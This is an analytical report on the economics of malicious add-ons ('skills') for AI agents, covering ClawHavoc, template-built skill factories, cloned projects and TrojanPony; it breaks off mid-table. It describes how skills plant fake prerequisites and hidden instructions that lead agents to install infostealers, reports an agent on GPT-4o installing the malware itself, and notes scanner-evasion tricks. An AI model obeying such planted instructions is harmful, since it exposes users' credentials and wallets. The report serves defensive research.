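# The economics of criminal attacks on AI agents, their users and their marketplaces

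## AI agents, their add-ons, and what an attack costs the attacker

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out tasks with tools, files and accounts, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. The user types a request, the model picks an action such as running a command or opening a web page, and the program performs it and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works this way, as does OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that went viral in early 2026. People extend their agents with add-ons written by strangers, and criminals now publish malicious add-ons among the useful ones. Most of these criminals want money, so anyone who can reconstruct their expenses and income has a fair chance of working out which defenses would make the attacks unprofitable.

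### What an add-on is, and what it can reach

The add-on that matters most here is the skill, a folder that gives an agent instructions for a new job. It contains a file named SKILL.md with the written instructions, plus optional folders for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates (Red Hat, 2026). The agent reads the instructions when a task calls for them and runs the scripts when the instructions refer to them. Users find skills on marketplaces, also called registries. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026).

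Agents can also be extended with MCP servers, packages and browser extensions. An MCP server is a program that offers outside tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes MCP servers from skills by where the code runs, with MCP code running on a separately administered server and skills running on the user's own machine. The distinction is less clear in practice, because many people run MCP servers as ordinary programs on their own laptops. Packages are bundles of code that programmers, and now their coding agents, install from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Browser extensions run inside the browser, where the user is already logged in to many accounts.

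Desktop operating systems generally give a program the rights of the person who started it, so when a user's agent runs a skill's script, the script can open whatever the user can open. Snyk (2026), a company that sells security scanning, lists what an OpenClaw skill inherits: the command line, the file system, credentials in configuration files, the ability to send email and chat messages, and a memory that lasts between sessions. Liu and colleagues show a skill presented as a calculator whose script does arithmetic but also opens a connection through which the attacker can control the machine. The attacker does not need to find a software flaw, usually the expensive part of a break-in, because the user has already given the script the necessary rights.

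Some users do run their agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with limited access, where the same skill can do much less. But defenders cannot identify the skills that steal by looking for those that request broad access, because such requests are normal. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of privileged actions, such as shell commands, network access or the use of credentials, and found them in 85%, though their test was a loose one that only matched wording.

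A developer's machine holds a lot worth stealing. API keys, the strings that let a program use a cloud account or a paid service, tend to be stored in the same few places on every machine. Session cookies are the tokens a browser keeps so that the user doesn't have to log in again, and a thief who copies one can often enter the account without the password or the second-factor code. Crypto wallets hold keys that move money irreversibly, so a thief who steals one doesn't need the "money mules" that a thief with bank passwords does. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) points out that banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with bank passwords needs mules to accept the reversible transfer and send on an irreversible one. The supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

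Criminals now steal access to AI models, since whoever holds the key can send requests at the owner's expense. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found only 12 working credentials, several of them for AI services, that developers had left in a collection of 238,180 published skills, so the keys worth stealing are probably on users' machines.

### A simple model of a campaign

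Suppose an attacker posts *n* listings on a marketplace, and each costs *c* to make and post. Each listing draws *r* installs a day and stays up for *t* days. A share *s* of the installs yields data that somebody will buy, at a value *v* each time. The attacker also pays a fixed sum *F* for malware, which criminals can rent from developers who maintain it, and for the command server that collects the stolen data. Then:

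Profit = n(r·t·s·v − c) − F

Set the profit to zero and solve for *t*, and the result is the break-even time, the number of days the listings must stay up before the campaign has paid for itself:

Break-even time = (c + F/n) / (r·s·v)

**All the numbers in this example are invented** to make the arithmetic easy. An attacker posts 300 listings at $1 each and spends $3,000 on malware and a server. Each listing draws 2 installs a day, and one install in ten yields data that sells for $10. The attacker therefore spends $3,300 and takes in $600 a day. Each of the other rows changes one of these numbers.

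| Invented case | Outlay | Income per day | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $3,300 | $600 | 5.5 days |
| Each listing costs $10 | $6,000 | $600 | 10 days |
| Stolen data worth $5 | $3,300 | $300 | 11 days |
| Only 30 listings | $3,030 | $60 | 50.5 days |
| 3,000 listings | $6,000 | $6,000 | 1 day |

In the base case each listing has to earn back $11, of which $10 is its share of the fixed cost *F*. A tenfold rise in the cost of posting therefore less than doubles the break-even time, while halving the value of the data, the number of installs, or the share of installs that yield something doubles it exactly. The last two rows show why an attacker would post hundreds of near-identical listings, mainly to spread *F* across them. ClawHavoc, for example, put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub with one server behind them.

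A charge on publishing therefore also hurts the biggest publishers most. At 3,000 listings, a rise in *c* from $1 to $10 raises the break-even time from 1 day to 5.5 days. Herley argues more generally that attacks that reach millions depend on costs that barely grow with the number of targets, and that any cost that grows in proportion to that number makes them unworkable.

If the marketplace deletes 30 of the 300 listings at random on the fourth day, the campaign has earned $2,400 and is still $900 short of breaking even. The other 270 listings earn $540 a day, so the attacker breaks even about four hours later than it otherwise would. Deleting the 30 most popular listings would cause a longer delay, because downloads are concentrated in a small share of skills. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of ClawHub's skills took 47% of all downloads. If malicious skills follow the same pattern,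 which is a guess, the delay would be about a day and a third.

Suppose instead that on the same day someone shuts down the server. All 300 listings are still up and people keep installing them, but the stolen data has nowhere to go. Income drops to zero at once and the attacker is out $900. A careful attacker can reduce the loss by keeping a spare server, or by having the malware look up a domain name that can be pointed at a new machine. Both precautions cost money, and published listings can switch servers only if the attacker built that in beforehand.

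The $10 is the weakest number in the example. If one install in ten yields $10, the average is $1 per install. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid roughly $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. An attacker who sold installs at 15 cents would need almost 37 days to break even instead of 5.5. Those prices are old, and a machine with an agent on it is probably worth more than the average infected PC of that period. The attack's profitability depends mostly on how much more, which can't be determined from the model.

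### Why many possible attacks never pay

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that attackers need to profit on average, and that this rules out most of what they could technically do. They wanted to explain why most people come to no harm in a given year even though most ignore most security advice. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, everyone with a bad password would constantly be a victim.

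Their answer is that an attacker on the internet faces a crowd rather than one person. The expected revenue is the sum, over everyone attacked, of the chance that each person succumbs times the gain from that person, reduced by the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud. The expected profit is that revenue minus the cost of reaching everyone. If most people resist, the revenue can fall below the cost, and then nobody mounts the attack, so even the careless few avoid it.

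Some people use their dog's name as their bank password. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of people do this, that a script can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. Together, these rates give one account per million people attacked. If a hundred criminals try the same trick, they all get into the same account and split the proceeds, so each earns on average a hundred-millionth of an account's value per person attacked.

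The percentages are assumptions, so this explanation fits the facts but is not a measurement. The same reasoning applies to agents, with one large difference. The dog's-name attack fails because the attacker must find out something different about every victim. A malicious skill needs no such research, because the keys are stored in standard places and the same script works on thousands of machines. That removes one of the main limits on attacks that Florêncio and Herley describe. The others still apply. Many installs yield nothing anybody will buy, rival thieves may already have sold the same cookies, and services cancel stolen keys.

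AI may also be weakening the economic limits on attacks. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula (profit per victim times number of victims, minus the cost of building the attack) and argue that language models make it affordable to treat each victim individually. In one test, they searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% of its hits correct, while a language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. At 2025 prices, the conventional search cost $1.50 and the cheapest language models cost roughly $60 to $100. The extra passwords would therefore cover the added cost if each was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing false hits is free. In the economic model, *s* and *v* rise while cost increases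 only slightly, so finding a million dogs' names may become affordable.

### Three things outside the model

The formula leaves out what the attacker could earn from other crimes. A defense that makes one kind of attack more expensive may simply move the attacker to another, which is called displacement. If the listings in the invented campaign survive ten days, the profit is $2,700. If the same attacker could make $2,000 in that time from malicious browser extensions, the attacker will switch once a listing costs more than about $3.33 to post, although skills would still be profitable. The malware disappears from the marketplace, but the attacker has lost only $700. Florêncio and Herley give a real example in the Chip-and-PIN cards common in Europe. Researchers had found an elegant way to use such a card without knowing its PIN, but European terminals also accepted American cards that had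 no such protection, so thieves had little reason to bother. Displacement usually leaves the attacker with less profit, since the next-best option is by definition worse. Even so, a drop in attacks on one marketplace is weak evidence of a drop in crime.

The risk of arrest is also missing. Florêncio and Herley assume it is negligible for internet attackers, and contrast their approach with an earlier model by Schechter and Smith in which the attacker's only cost is the chance of getting caught and losing the winnings. For someone who rents out malware to hundreds of customers under one brand name, the risk may well be large enough to matter. It could be added to *F* as the chance of arrest times what the attacker thinks prison would cost, though nobody has a good estimate of either.

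A thief who empties an account gains at most what the victim loses, and often a small fraction of it. Some attacks bring in nothing. Snyk's researchers found malicious skills containing instructions to delete system files, with no evident benefit to whoever wrote them. A model that assumes attackers seek profit will not predict such attacks, and victims' total losses do not show how much criminals earn.

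### Reading figures from firms that sell security

Much of the evidence on attacks against agents comes from companies that sell protection against those attacks. These companies often see the malware first, and without them there would be little to study. Alarming figures also help their sales, so it is useful to check what each figure measures.

The headline of Snyk's February 2026 report doesn't match its body. The headline claimed prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. (Prompt injection is text planted where an AI model will read it, written to make the model act against its user.) In the body, 1,467 is the number of skills, out of 3,984, with a security flaw of any severity, including careless handling of passwords, and the 36% is that number as a share of the total. Reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 skills, or 1.9%, and the prompt-injection detector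 flagged 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. The report ends with a section on Snyk's products. A later write-up by the same team, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues' *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, leads with the 76 and is more careful throughout. It reports hard-coded secrets in 34 ClawHub skills, under 1%, compared with 10.9% in the February report.

Snyk also told readers that anyone who had installed a skill in the past month had a 13% chance of having installed one with a critical flaw. That holds only if people pick skills at random, and they don't. Snyk's critical-level detectors flagged none of the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh.

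A scanner's alarm is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. When the researchers examined the surrounding software projects for 2,887 cases that two of the tools had flagged, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That figure is limited because the check left out ClawHub, whose skills come without a linked project, and because a patient attacker could build a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill.

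The most reliable counts of malicious skills come from running them. Liu and colleagues started with 98,380 skills from two registries and selected 4,287 that contained suspicious patterns. They ran these in isolated containers with fake keys as bait, then manually reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600 of the original set. This is surely an undercount, because they didn't run the other 94,093 and malware can stay inactive for longer than the 60 seconds allowed for each run.

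None of these studies measures how many installs led to a theft or what the thief gained, which are the figures the profit model most needs. Download counts are the usual substitute, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate them. When a report gives a dollar figure for the damage, it may be the victims' losses, the criminals' income, or an extrapolation from a survey, and it helps to know which. Herley concluded that the widely quoted estimates of cybercrime losses rest on bad statistics and are wrong by orders of magnitude.

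## ClawHavoc: hundreds of malicious skills, one server

At the end of January 2026, a handful of accounts began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub, and within a week the marketplace held several hundred of them. Most were near-copies of one another. Nearly all led users to an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, session cookies, keys and crypto wallets and sends them to its operator. The campaign's name comes from *ClawHavoc* (2026), published by Koi, which sells protection against malicious add-ons. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help check all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace.

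### A week of uploads

An account called aslaep123 made the first known upload on 27 January, a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket with the misspelled name polymarket-traiding-bot. Over the next two days, the account added skills for Reddit trends and the crypto exchange Bybit. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January in *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). Its researchers found the first one within a few minutes because many of the skills had the attackers' commands in plain text in the opening paragraph.

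Most of the malicious skills followed between 31 January and 2 February. OpenSourceMalware's list from those days has 386 skills from seven accounts, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. That account posted skills on about 13 themes, repeating each one many times under names that differed only in a random ending. One auto-updater appeared 28 times.

Many of the disguises were meant to appeal to people with crypto. By Koi's rough tally, 111 skills posed as wallet trackers and similar crypto tools and 34 as Polymarket bots. Others had wider appeal, such as the 57 YouTube utilities and the 51 tools for stock prices and trends on X. Another 29 imitated ClawHub's own command-line program, often under a misspelled name. OpenClaw had changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw between 27 and 29 January, and *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, argues that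 the confusion made imitations harder to recognise.

Uploading took very little. Antiy found that ClawHub let anyone publish who had a GitHub account at least a week old.

### From fake prerequisite to stolen files

The skills contained almost no code. Each had 500 to 700 lines of documentation that described the advertised function in convincing detail, and Antiy suspects that a language model wrote them. The documentation included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to first install a helper program, which was the malware. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. The criminal persuades people to run a harmful command themselves by presenting it as a repair or a setup step.

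Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, along with the password. The protection kept antivirus scanners from looking inside. Mac users usually got a link to a page on a text-sharing site, which had a command to copy into the terminal. The command displayed an official-looking address while it fetched the malware from the shared server. Koi identified the Mac malware as Atomic Stealer, which its developers rent out to other criminals.

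The Mac malware opened a fake system window to get the user's password and requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. It then gathered browser passwords and cookies, the Apple keychain, notes, documents and wallet files, and uploaded them in one archive. Trend Micro, a security company that analysed two samples, found that this version skipped the .env files where developers often keep their keys for AI services. The attackers apparently used a general-purpose Mac infostealer without adapting it to target people who run agents. Koi found one skill, a fake weather tool called rankaj, that targeted OpenClaw's own key file, but it used other methods and Koi did not count it as part of the campaign.

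Sometimes the agent installed the fake helper itself. In Trend Micro's tests, OpenClaw running on GPT-4o either installed it silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Running on Claude Opus 4.5, OpenClaw recognised the trick and stopped. Current models are well ahead of both, so the tests mainly show what early users were exposed to.

None of this required malware in the skill. On 2 February, Google's VirusTotal service ran one of hightower6eu's finance skills through dozens of antivirus engines, and none flagged it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes the workflow itself as the malware.

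The shared server's documented role was distributing the Mac malware, though researchers usually describe it as the campaign's command server. Stolen data went to a separate web domain, which Trend Micro found in the upload request. The Windows malware was on GitHub, and OpenSourceMalware's breakdown of hightower6eu's uploads shows 341 skills pointing to one GitHub download and 12 to another. The campaign therefore depended on a few shared pieces. Removing the two GitHub files would have disabled the Windows attack in about 350 skills. Shutting down the server would have stopped new Mac infections, but anyone already infected could still have lost data through the other domain.

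If the server went down, the attackers could edit the text-sharing page to point to a new one without touching the published skills. The commands in several of the earliest skills contacted the server directly, so those skills would have stopped working.

### Who counted what

Published totals for ClawHub's malicious skills run from 28 to 1,184. They mostly agree once it is clear what each researcher was counting.

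OpenSourceMalware's counts of 28 and 386 skills overlap, so adding them would count some skills twice. Its breakdown of the 386 by account includes skills from aslaep123 that date from the first three days. An earlier version of its report gave a lower number than 28 for those days, which Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub* repeated as at least 14.

Koi found 341 malicious skills in its first audit and assigned 335 of them to ClawHavoc. Three of the other six are aslaep123's early skills, which Koi treats as a separate campaign because they used a different fake helper. However, their Mac version downloaded its malware from the same server, and most other accounts of ClawHavoc start with them. Koi's later figure of 824, dated 16 February, also counts all malicious skills, out of more than 10,700 on the marketplace. The number had more than doubled,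 but the malicious share of the marketplace had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

VirusTotal's 314 covers one account's skills on one day, with more still coming in. Antiy counted 1,184 by searching ClawHub's history, including skills the site had already deleted, and attributed them to 12 accounts. It attributed 677 to hightower6eu, almost twice OpenSourceMalware's 354. Antiy counts "packages", so it may have included successive versions of the same skill, but it doesn't explain the difference.

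Acronis, a backup and security company, counted more than 575 malicious skills, including some that installed cryptocurrency miners. SecuriTricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026) reported that number on 11 May. Pogorelec (2026), *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, repeated it on 10 November in a news story about Acronis's latest threat report, so the story does not describe a new outbreak. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* gives Acronis's figures for the two largest publishers, 334 skills from hightower6eu and 199 from sakaen736jih.

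| Who counted | As of | What they counted | Total | From hightower6eu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | 27–29 January | Malicious skills in the first wave | 28 | not given |
| Koi | 1 February | All malicious skills among 2,857 | 341 | not given |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | One account's skills | 314 | 314 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from seven accounts | 386 | 354 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's history | 1,184 | 677 |
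| Koi | 16 February | All malicious skills among more than 10,700 | 824 | not given |
| Acronis, in SecurityWeek | Spring 2026 | Skills from 13 accounts | about 575 | 334 |

### The wild sample in MalSkillBench

The most carefully checked collection comes from an academic paper, *MalSkillBench*, in which Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) used real malicious skills to test how well scanners detect them. They began with the names and accounts in public reports, crawled ClawHub and its mirrors for anything else by the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from version histories. Two security researchers then reviewed each candidate by hand. This produced 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts.

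Of these skills, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite as cover, 569 (81%) were published by just two accounts, and 247 targeted cryptocurrency. Only 12 were written to change the agent's own goals, identity or instructions, a kind of attack with no equivalent in older package malware.

Some of the concentration comes from the search method. A search that starts from reported accounts and then collects their other uploads will find big, known campaigns but miss a careful criminal who uploaded one skill and attracted no publicity. Still, two accounts also made up 93% of Acronis's total and 90% of Antiy's, so a few publishers probably dominated in those weeks.

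Whether a fake prerequisite counts as prompt injection depends on whether a person or an agent reads it. Guo and colleagues illustrate prompt injection with a fake prerequisite, in effect a phishing email rewritten for an agent, yet they report that prompt injection is nearly absent from the sample found in the wild. These statements are consistent if attacks are classified by their payload, which was ordinary malware, rather than by how they persuade the target. It made little difference to the attacker whether the person or the agent installed the helper.

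### Why downloads are not victims

OpenSourceMalware put hightower6eu's downloads at almost 7,000. ClawSafety (2026), a website about OpenClaw malware, described roughly the same number as "7,000+ victims". But a download leads to a theft only if the user or the agent follows the fake prerequisite and the computer runs the file. On a Mac, the user also has to type a password into the fake window, and Trend Micro found that Apple's security check rejected the file. Some people would have stopped at each step.

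Some of the downloads were probably the researchers' own. The 7,000 downloads average about 20 for each of the 354 skills, and Koi and VirusTotal were both analysing nearly the whole marketplace in those same days. One person may also have downloaded several copies, and publishers can inflate their own numbers. On the other hand, ClawHub's counter would not include downloads from other sites, where Trend Micro found the same skills.

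Downloads were distributed very unevenly. One skill by the account zaycv posed as ClawHub's own command-line tool and had 7,743 downloads, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. That is more than all of hightower6eu's skills combined. Antiy found 60 packages from another account, moonshine-100rze, still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total.

ClawHub deleted zaycv's skill on 3 February. A renamed version appeared later that day and had nearly 100 installs by the time Snyk published its findings on 4 February. The deletion made almost no extra work for zaycv but lost the skill much of its audience, since a listing with thousands of downloads looks trustworthy and its replacement starts with none.

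### The attackers' ledger

The table lists what a publisher like hightower6eu needed for a month. The rows marked as estimates are guesses, and no researcher has published the attackers' actual bills.

| What they needed | How they got it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mac infostealer | Rented | $500–1,000 a month, Koi's price for Atomic Stealer |
| Windows malware | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delivery server | Presumably rented | $10–100 a month (estimate) |
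| Hosting on GitHub and text-sharing sites | Free | $0 |
| Publisher accounts | Free, or possibly hijacked | $0 and a week's wait |
| The ClickFix trick | Reused from earlier campaigns | $0 |
| About 13 skill texts | Made once, then copied | A day or so of work (estimate) |

The domain that received the stolen data may have come with the rental. Trend Micro found that each upload included a user number, 47, and a build tag, which would make sense if many customers shared one collection service.

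Excluding labour and the Windows malware, the outlay comes to roughly $500 to $1,100, or $1.50 to $3 for each of hightower6eu's 354 skills. Each additional copy cost almost nothing, so *c* in the break-even formula was close to zero. *F* was mostly the rental fee.

Nobody knows how many of the 7,000 downloads ended in a theft. If one in a hundred did, each of those 70 machines would have had to bring in $7 to $16 to cover the month's rent. At one in ten, each would have needed to bring in between 73 cents and $1.57. That is still several times the 10 to 18 cents per infected machine that Herley cites from older bulk markets, so even at that rate hightower6eu could not have covered the rent by selling access in bulk at those prices. A single crypto wallet holding $1,100 would have paid for the month, which may be why so many of the disguises were aimed at traders.

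The calculation counts the full rent against the ClawHub campaign. If the same customer was also spreading Atomic Stealer through cracked Mac software, an older route that Trend Micro documented in 2025, the skills added little cost and needed to earn much less.

### The server after exposure

Koi and OpenSourceMalware had published the server's address by the start of February, and Snyk told readers to block it, but the server kept running. URLhaus (2026), a public database of web addresses that distribute malware, listed four files on it as online on 12 and 13 February. One was the same file, with the same name, that Koi and VirusTotal had already examined.

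It was still active more than three months after the first disclosures, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which studied ClawHub from February to May. In mid-May the team found that a skill called omnicogg was still available for download and pointed to the old address, although another company had exposed the skill in March. Its author had padded the file with 22 megabytes of filler, enough to make many scanners skip it.

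Attackers have reason to keep an exposed server running if it is cheap and old copies of the skills still send people to it. ClawHub took down the 39 skills that Trend Micro had studied, but their code remained in the project's GitHub repository. Trend Micro counted more than 2,200 malicious skills across GitHub.

The hosting company evidently did not remove the server either. URLhaus places the address in a network run by OmegaTech, a firm registered in the Seychelles. ConnectWise's *OmegaTech* reports that from January to June, the firm's addresses made up 0.55% of the addresses in ConnectWise's security incidents but appeared in about 14% of the incidents. ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service firms, does not mention ClawHavoc and says its data do not prove that OmegaTech knowingly helps criminals.

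Attackers kept using the method without the original server. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a later round in which two accounts used more than 40 skills to send people to a convincing imitation of an OpenClaw website. This got past the VirusTotal scanning that ClawHub had adopted by then. On 17 May Unit 42 saw two new skills for users of the charting service TradingView, with the same fake prerequisite and the same kind of text-sharing page but a new server and a different infostealer. These could equally have come from the original group or from someone copying the February reports, which described the method in enough detail to reproduce it.

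### Earnings and identity

Koi, OpenSourceMalware, Antiy and Trend Micro all examined the malware, but none published the number of infected machines or an estimate of the attackers' income. In February the blockchain security firm SlowMist knew of no clear case of crypto theft through ClawHub, according to Crypto News Navigator's *ClawHub hosts AI agent skills enabling supply chain attacks*. This is only weak evidence that little was stolen, because people who lose a wallet to an infostealer often can't tell which download was responsible.

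Some evidence links the accounts. OpenSourceMalware noticed that zaycv's skills downloaded files from aslaep123's GitHub account, and one of zaycv's later skills used the same GitHub download as 12 of hightower6eu's. Antiy decrypted the settings of several Mac samples and found the same build tag and collection domain in all of them. The simplest explanation is that one customer of the rental service had several accounts, but a few distributors (criminals paid to get malware onto victims' machines) working for the same customer would leave the same traces. Antiy considers the relationships unresolved, and PolySwarm, a malware-analysis company, thinks some of the accounts may have belonged to ordinary users before attackers took them over.

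PolySwarm and SlowMist both note that the server's address was previously associated with Poseidon, a Portuguese-speaking criminal group. This is weak evidence for blaming Poseidon, because the Poseidon activity may well date from an earlier user of the address. OmegaTech's network has existed only since January 2026, and ConnectWise found that other networks had previously used all 20 of the OmegaTech address blocks it examined.

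## Skill factories: copying trusted brands and popular tools

ClawHavoc's publishers relied on near-identical copies of their own fake tools. Other criminals make their copies more convincing by imitating brands or tools that people already trust. Some write a template and fill in company names, while others copy an entire popular project and add a few malicious lines. Either way, a convincing copy costs almost nothing to make.

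### One template, 85 brands

The best-documented template was used by a single publisher, who accounted for 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed by running suspicious skills from two registries. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, across 15 industries including finance, healthcare and office software, and all of them contained the same 26 lines. The shared text included the phrase "Your credentials, your choice" and a promise that credentials never left the machine. Meanwhile, the skills made the user's machine download a script from the attacker's server and run it immediately.

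The publisher mostly customised the parts a user might see. Liu and colleagues found brand-specific changes in 71% of the parts that collect credentials, 80% of the parts that send data out, and only 13% of the hidden parts that steer the agent. A person taking ten minutes per brand could fill in 85 names in about 14 hours, and a script could do it in minutes.

One operation almost certainly made all 85. They share one publisher ID, which Liu and colleagues anonymise as smp_170, and unrelated authors are very unlikely to have written the same 26 lines. But nobody has identified who is behind the account, and the researchers don't link it to any name, payment or earlier campaign. Several criminals could have shared it, or one could have bought the template from another, so when the researchers call smp_170 a "single actor", it is safest to read that as one publisher.

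A shared template doesn't prove malice either. A legitimate company that makes connectors for 85 online services would also generate them from one file, and its skills would ask for credentials and download an installer too. The evidence against smp_170 is what its skills did in the test containers. Two researchers reviewed each suspect skill separately, and both had to call it malicious. The registries later removed all 157 skills. Liu and colleagues treat this as outside confirmation, but it is fairly weak, since a registry has little to lose by deleting a reported listing.

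The template that made the copies easy to produce also makes them easy to find. A registry could compare each new skill with its existing ones and flag 26 matching lines without interpreting them. Liu and colleagues think such a check would have stopped the largest campaign they identified, with very little computation. Neither registry vetted skills, and malicious ones stayed up for as long as three months.

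Liu and colleagues also describe a behavioural fingerprint, collecting credentials and running a downloaded script, that appeared in 83 of the 85 factory skills and only 5 of the other 72 malicious ones. That comparison leaves out harmless skills, many of which probably read an API key and download an installer too. The fingerprint would therefore work well for assigning a known malicious skill to the factory but much less well for finding malicious skills.

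The text comparison also has a weakness, because a language model can reword 26 lines for every copy at very little cost. Smp_170 had no reason to do this while nobody was comparing the text. If registries begin to compare it, attackers will presumably start rewording, and defenders will have to look for something harder to vary.

### Different authors, one destination

The destination of the stolen data is harder to vary. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (June 2026), Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé scanned the instructions of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious. Leaving out the dummy addresses that appear in security tutorials, they found five groups, with 19 skills in all, in which skills by apparently unrelated authors pointed to the same live domain.

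The groups had two to five skills each. In one, three skills posed as finance tools and sent keys to the same address. Another group, with five skills, hid an installer in encoded text, much like ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites, and a third group's code could replicate itself. Most of the groups used harmless-looking names, so neither the names nor the authors would have shown that the skills were malicious.

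A shared domain is better evidence of a common owner than shared text, because anyone can copy a skill's text but only whoever controls the domain receives what the skill steals. It doesn't prove that one person wrote all the skills in a group. Customers of a malware rental service may share its collection server, as the ClawHavoc customers probably did. A careless imitator may also copy a skill without changing the address, in which case the copy earns money for the original attacker.

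If searches for shared domains also led attackers to use a separate domain for each listing, the expense of domains would move from the fixed cost *F* to *c*. In the invented campaign from the first section, a $10 domain for each of the 300 listings would raise the outlay from $3,300 to $6,300 and the break-even time from 5.5 days to 10.5. Attackers can avoid much of this expense by using free subdomains, though these may still lead to one server. Running a server for every listing would be far more expensive.

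### Copying the whole project

Cloning a skill takes even less work than writing a template, because someone else has already written a useful skill. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate skill for making PowerPoint files that differed from the original by three added lines out of 487. The added lines were instructions for the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

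Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, describes a much larger case in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. On 2 July 2026 a GitHub user called karli-paperclip registered a domain and an organisation with names almost identical to those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied its entire source code, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, Vercel's skill marketplace, and people were installing them. The skills were still clean at that point.

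The attacker changed them on 11 July by adding the same setup guide in seven places. The guide had a command that fetched a program from the attacker's server and ran it. The program searched for more than 100 files where developers keep SSH keys, cloud credentials and similar secrets, and sent back whatever it found. Agents were supposed to open the guide only when they needed to install or start Paperclip, so anyone who read just a skill's main file would have seen ordinary instructions. The skills also warned agents against installing Paperclip the legitimate way.

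Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Zenity Labs stresses that these are not unique users, and its figures suggest that most people or machines installed all six skills together. On 11 July the marketplace showed 46,600 installs across the six skills and 7,800 for the leading one, almost exactly a sixth of the total. Later, each skill had about 300,000 installs. The 1.7 million therefore probably represents about 300,000 installations of the set.

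Even 300,000 is an upper limit on the number of possible victims. It includes clean copies from before 11 July, which became dangerous only if the user updated them, and repeat installs by automated systems. It also includes people who never asked their agent to set up Paperclip. Bots may also have inflated the count, since the project was nine days old and had almost 8,000 installs of each skill in a day, though Zenity Labs doesn't allege this.

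The attacker could break even with a low success rate. The program was a script of about 10 kilobytes that read files from standard locations, and Zenity Labs attributes it to the attacker, who therefore presumably paid no rental fee. If the domain and servers cost $200 and one installation in a thousand led to a theft, both of which are guesses, each of the 300 affected machines would have had to bring in 67 cents to cover the outlay. By comparison, the ClawHavoc account hightower6eu needed $7 to $16 from each machine if one download in a hundred led to a theft.

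The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, with much less success. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours on 13 July and the other within an hour on 20 July, although PyPI kept recording downloads of them until 26 July. The malicious skills, which sent stolen data to the same address, went unnoticed for three weeks. This is about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the evidence on skills. The skills probably lasted longer partly because they only contained an instruction to fetch the infostealer, while the packages contained the infostealer itself. The rest of the difference is presumably because many researchers watch PyPI and few were watching skills.sh.

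In a press release on 6 August, Zenity (2026) mentions another malicious skill that gained more than 250,000 installs over several months and reached a marketplace's top 150. Its researchers also traced one skill to hundreds of package names that somebody had reserved but left empty. Reserving a name is normally free. An attacker with a stock of plausible names can quickly replace a deleted package, and can wait to see which names agents try to install before writing any malware.

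### When other people keep the copies alive

The TrojanPony campaign shows how copies can outlast the account that made them. The security company AIR Security described it on 26 November 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises the company's findings. From July, an account published "improved" versions of popular add-ons for coding agents, including ponytail. The copies did everything the originals did, so users had little reason to suspect them, but they also installed the infostealer MopsStealer on Windows computers.

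The attackers got much of their credibility from a real program. Each fake add-on contained the genuine, digitally signed updater of the text editor Notepad++ under another name. When the updater starts, it loads a library file from its own folder, where the attackers had put a malicious file with the expected name. The program that Windows started was therefore properly signed. The attackers used this kit in every wave of the campaign.

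AIR Security counted 487 public repositories with the kit on 26 November. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the breakdown:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
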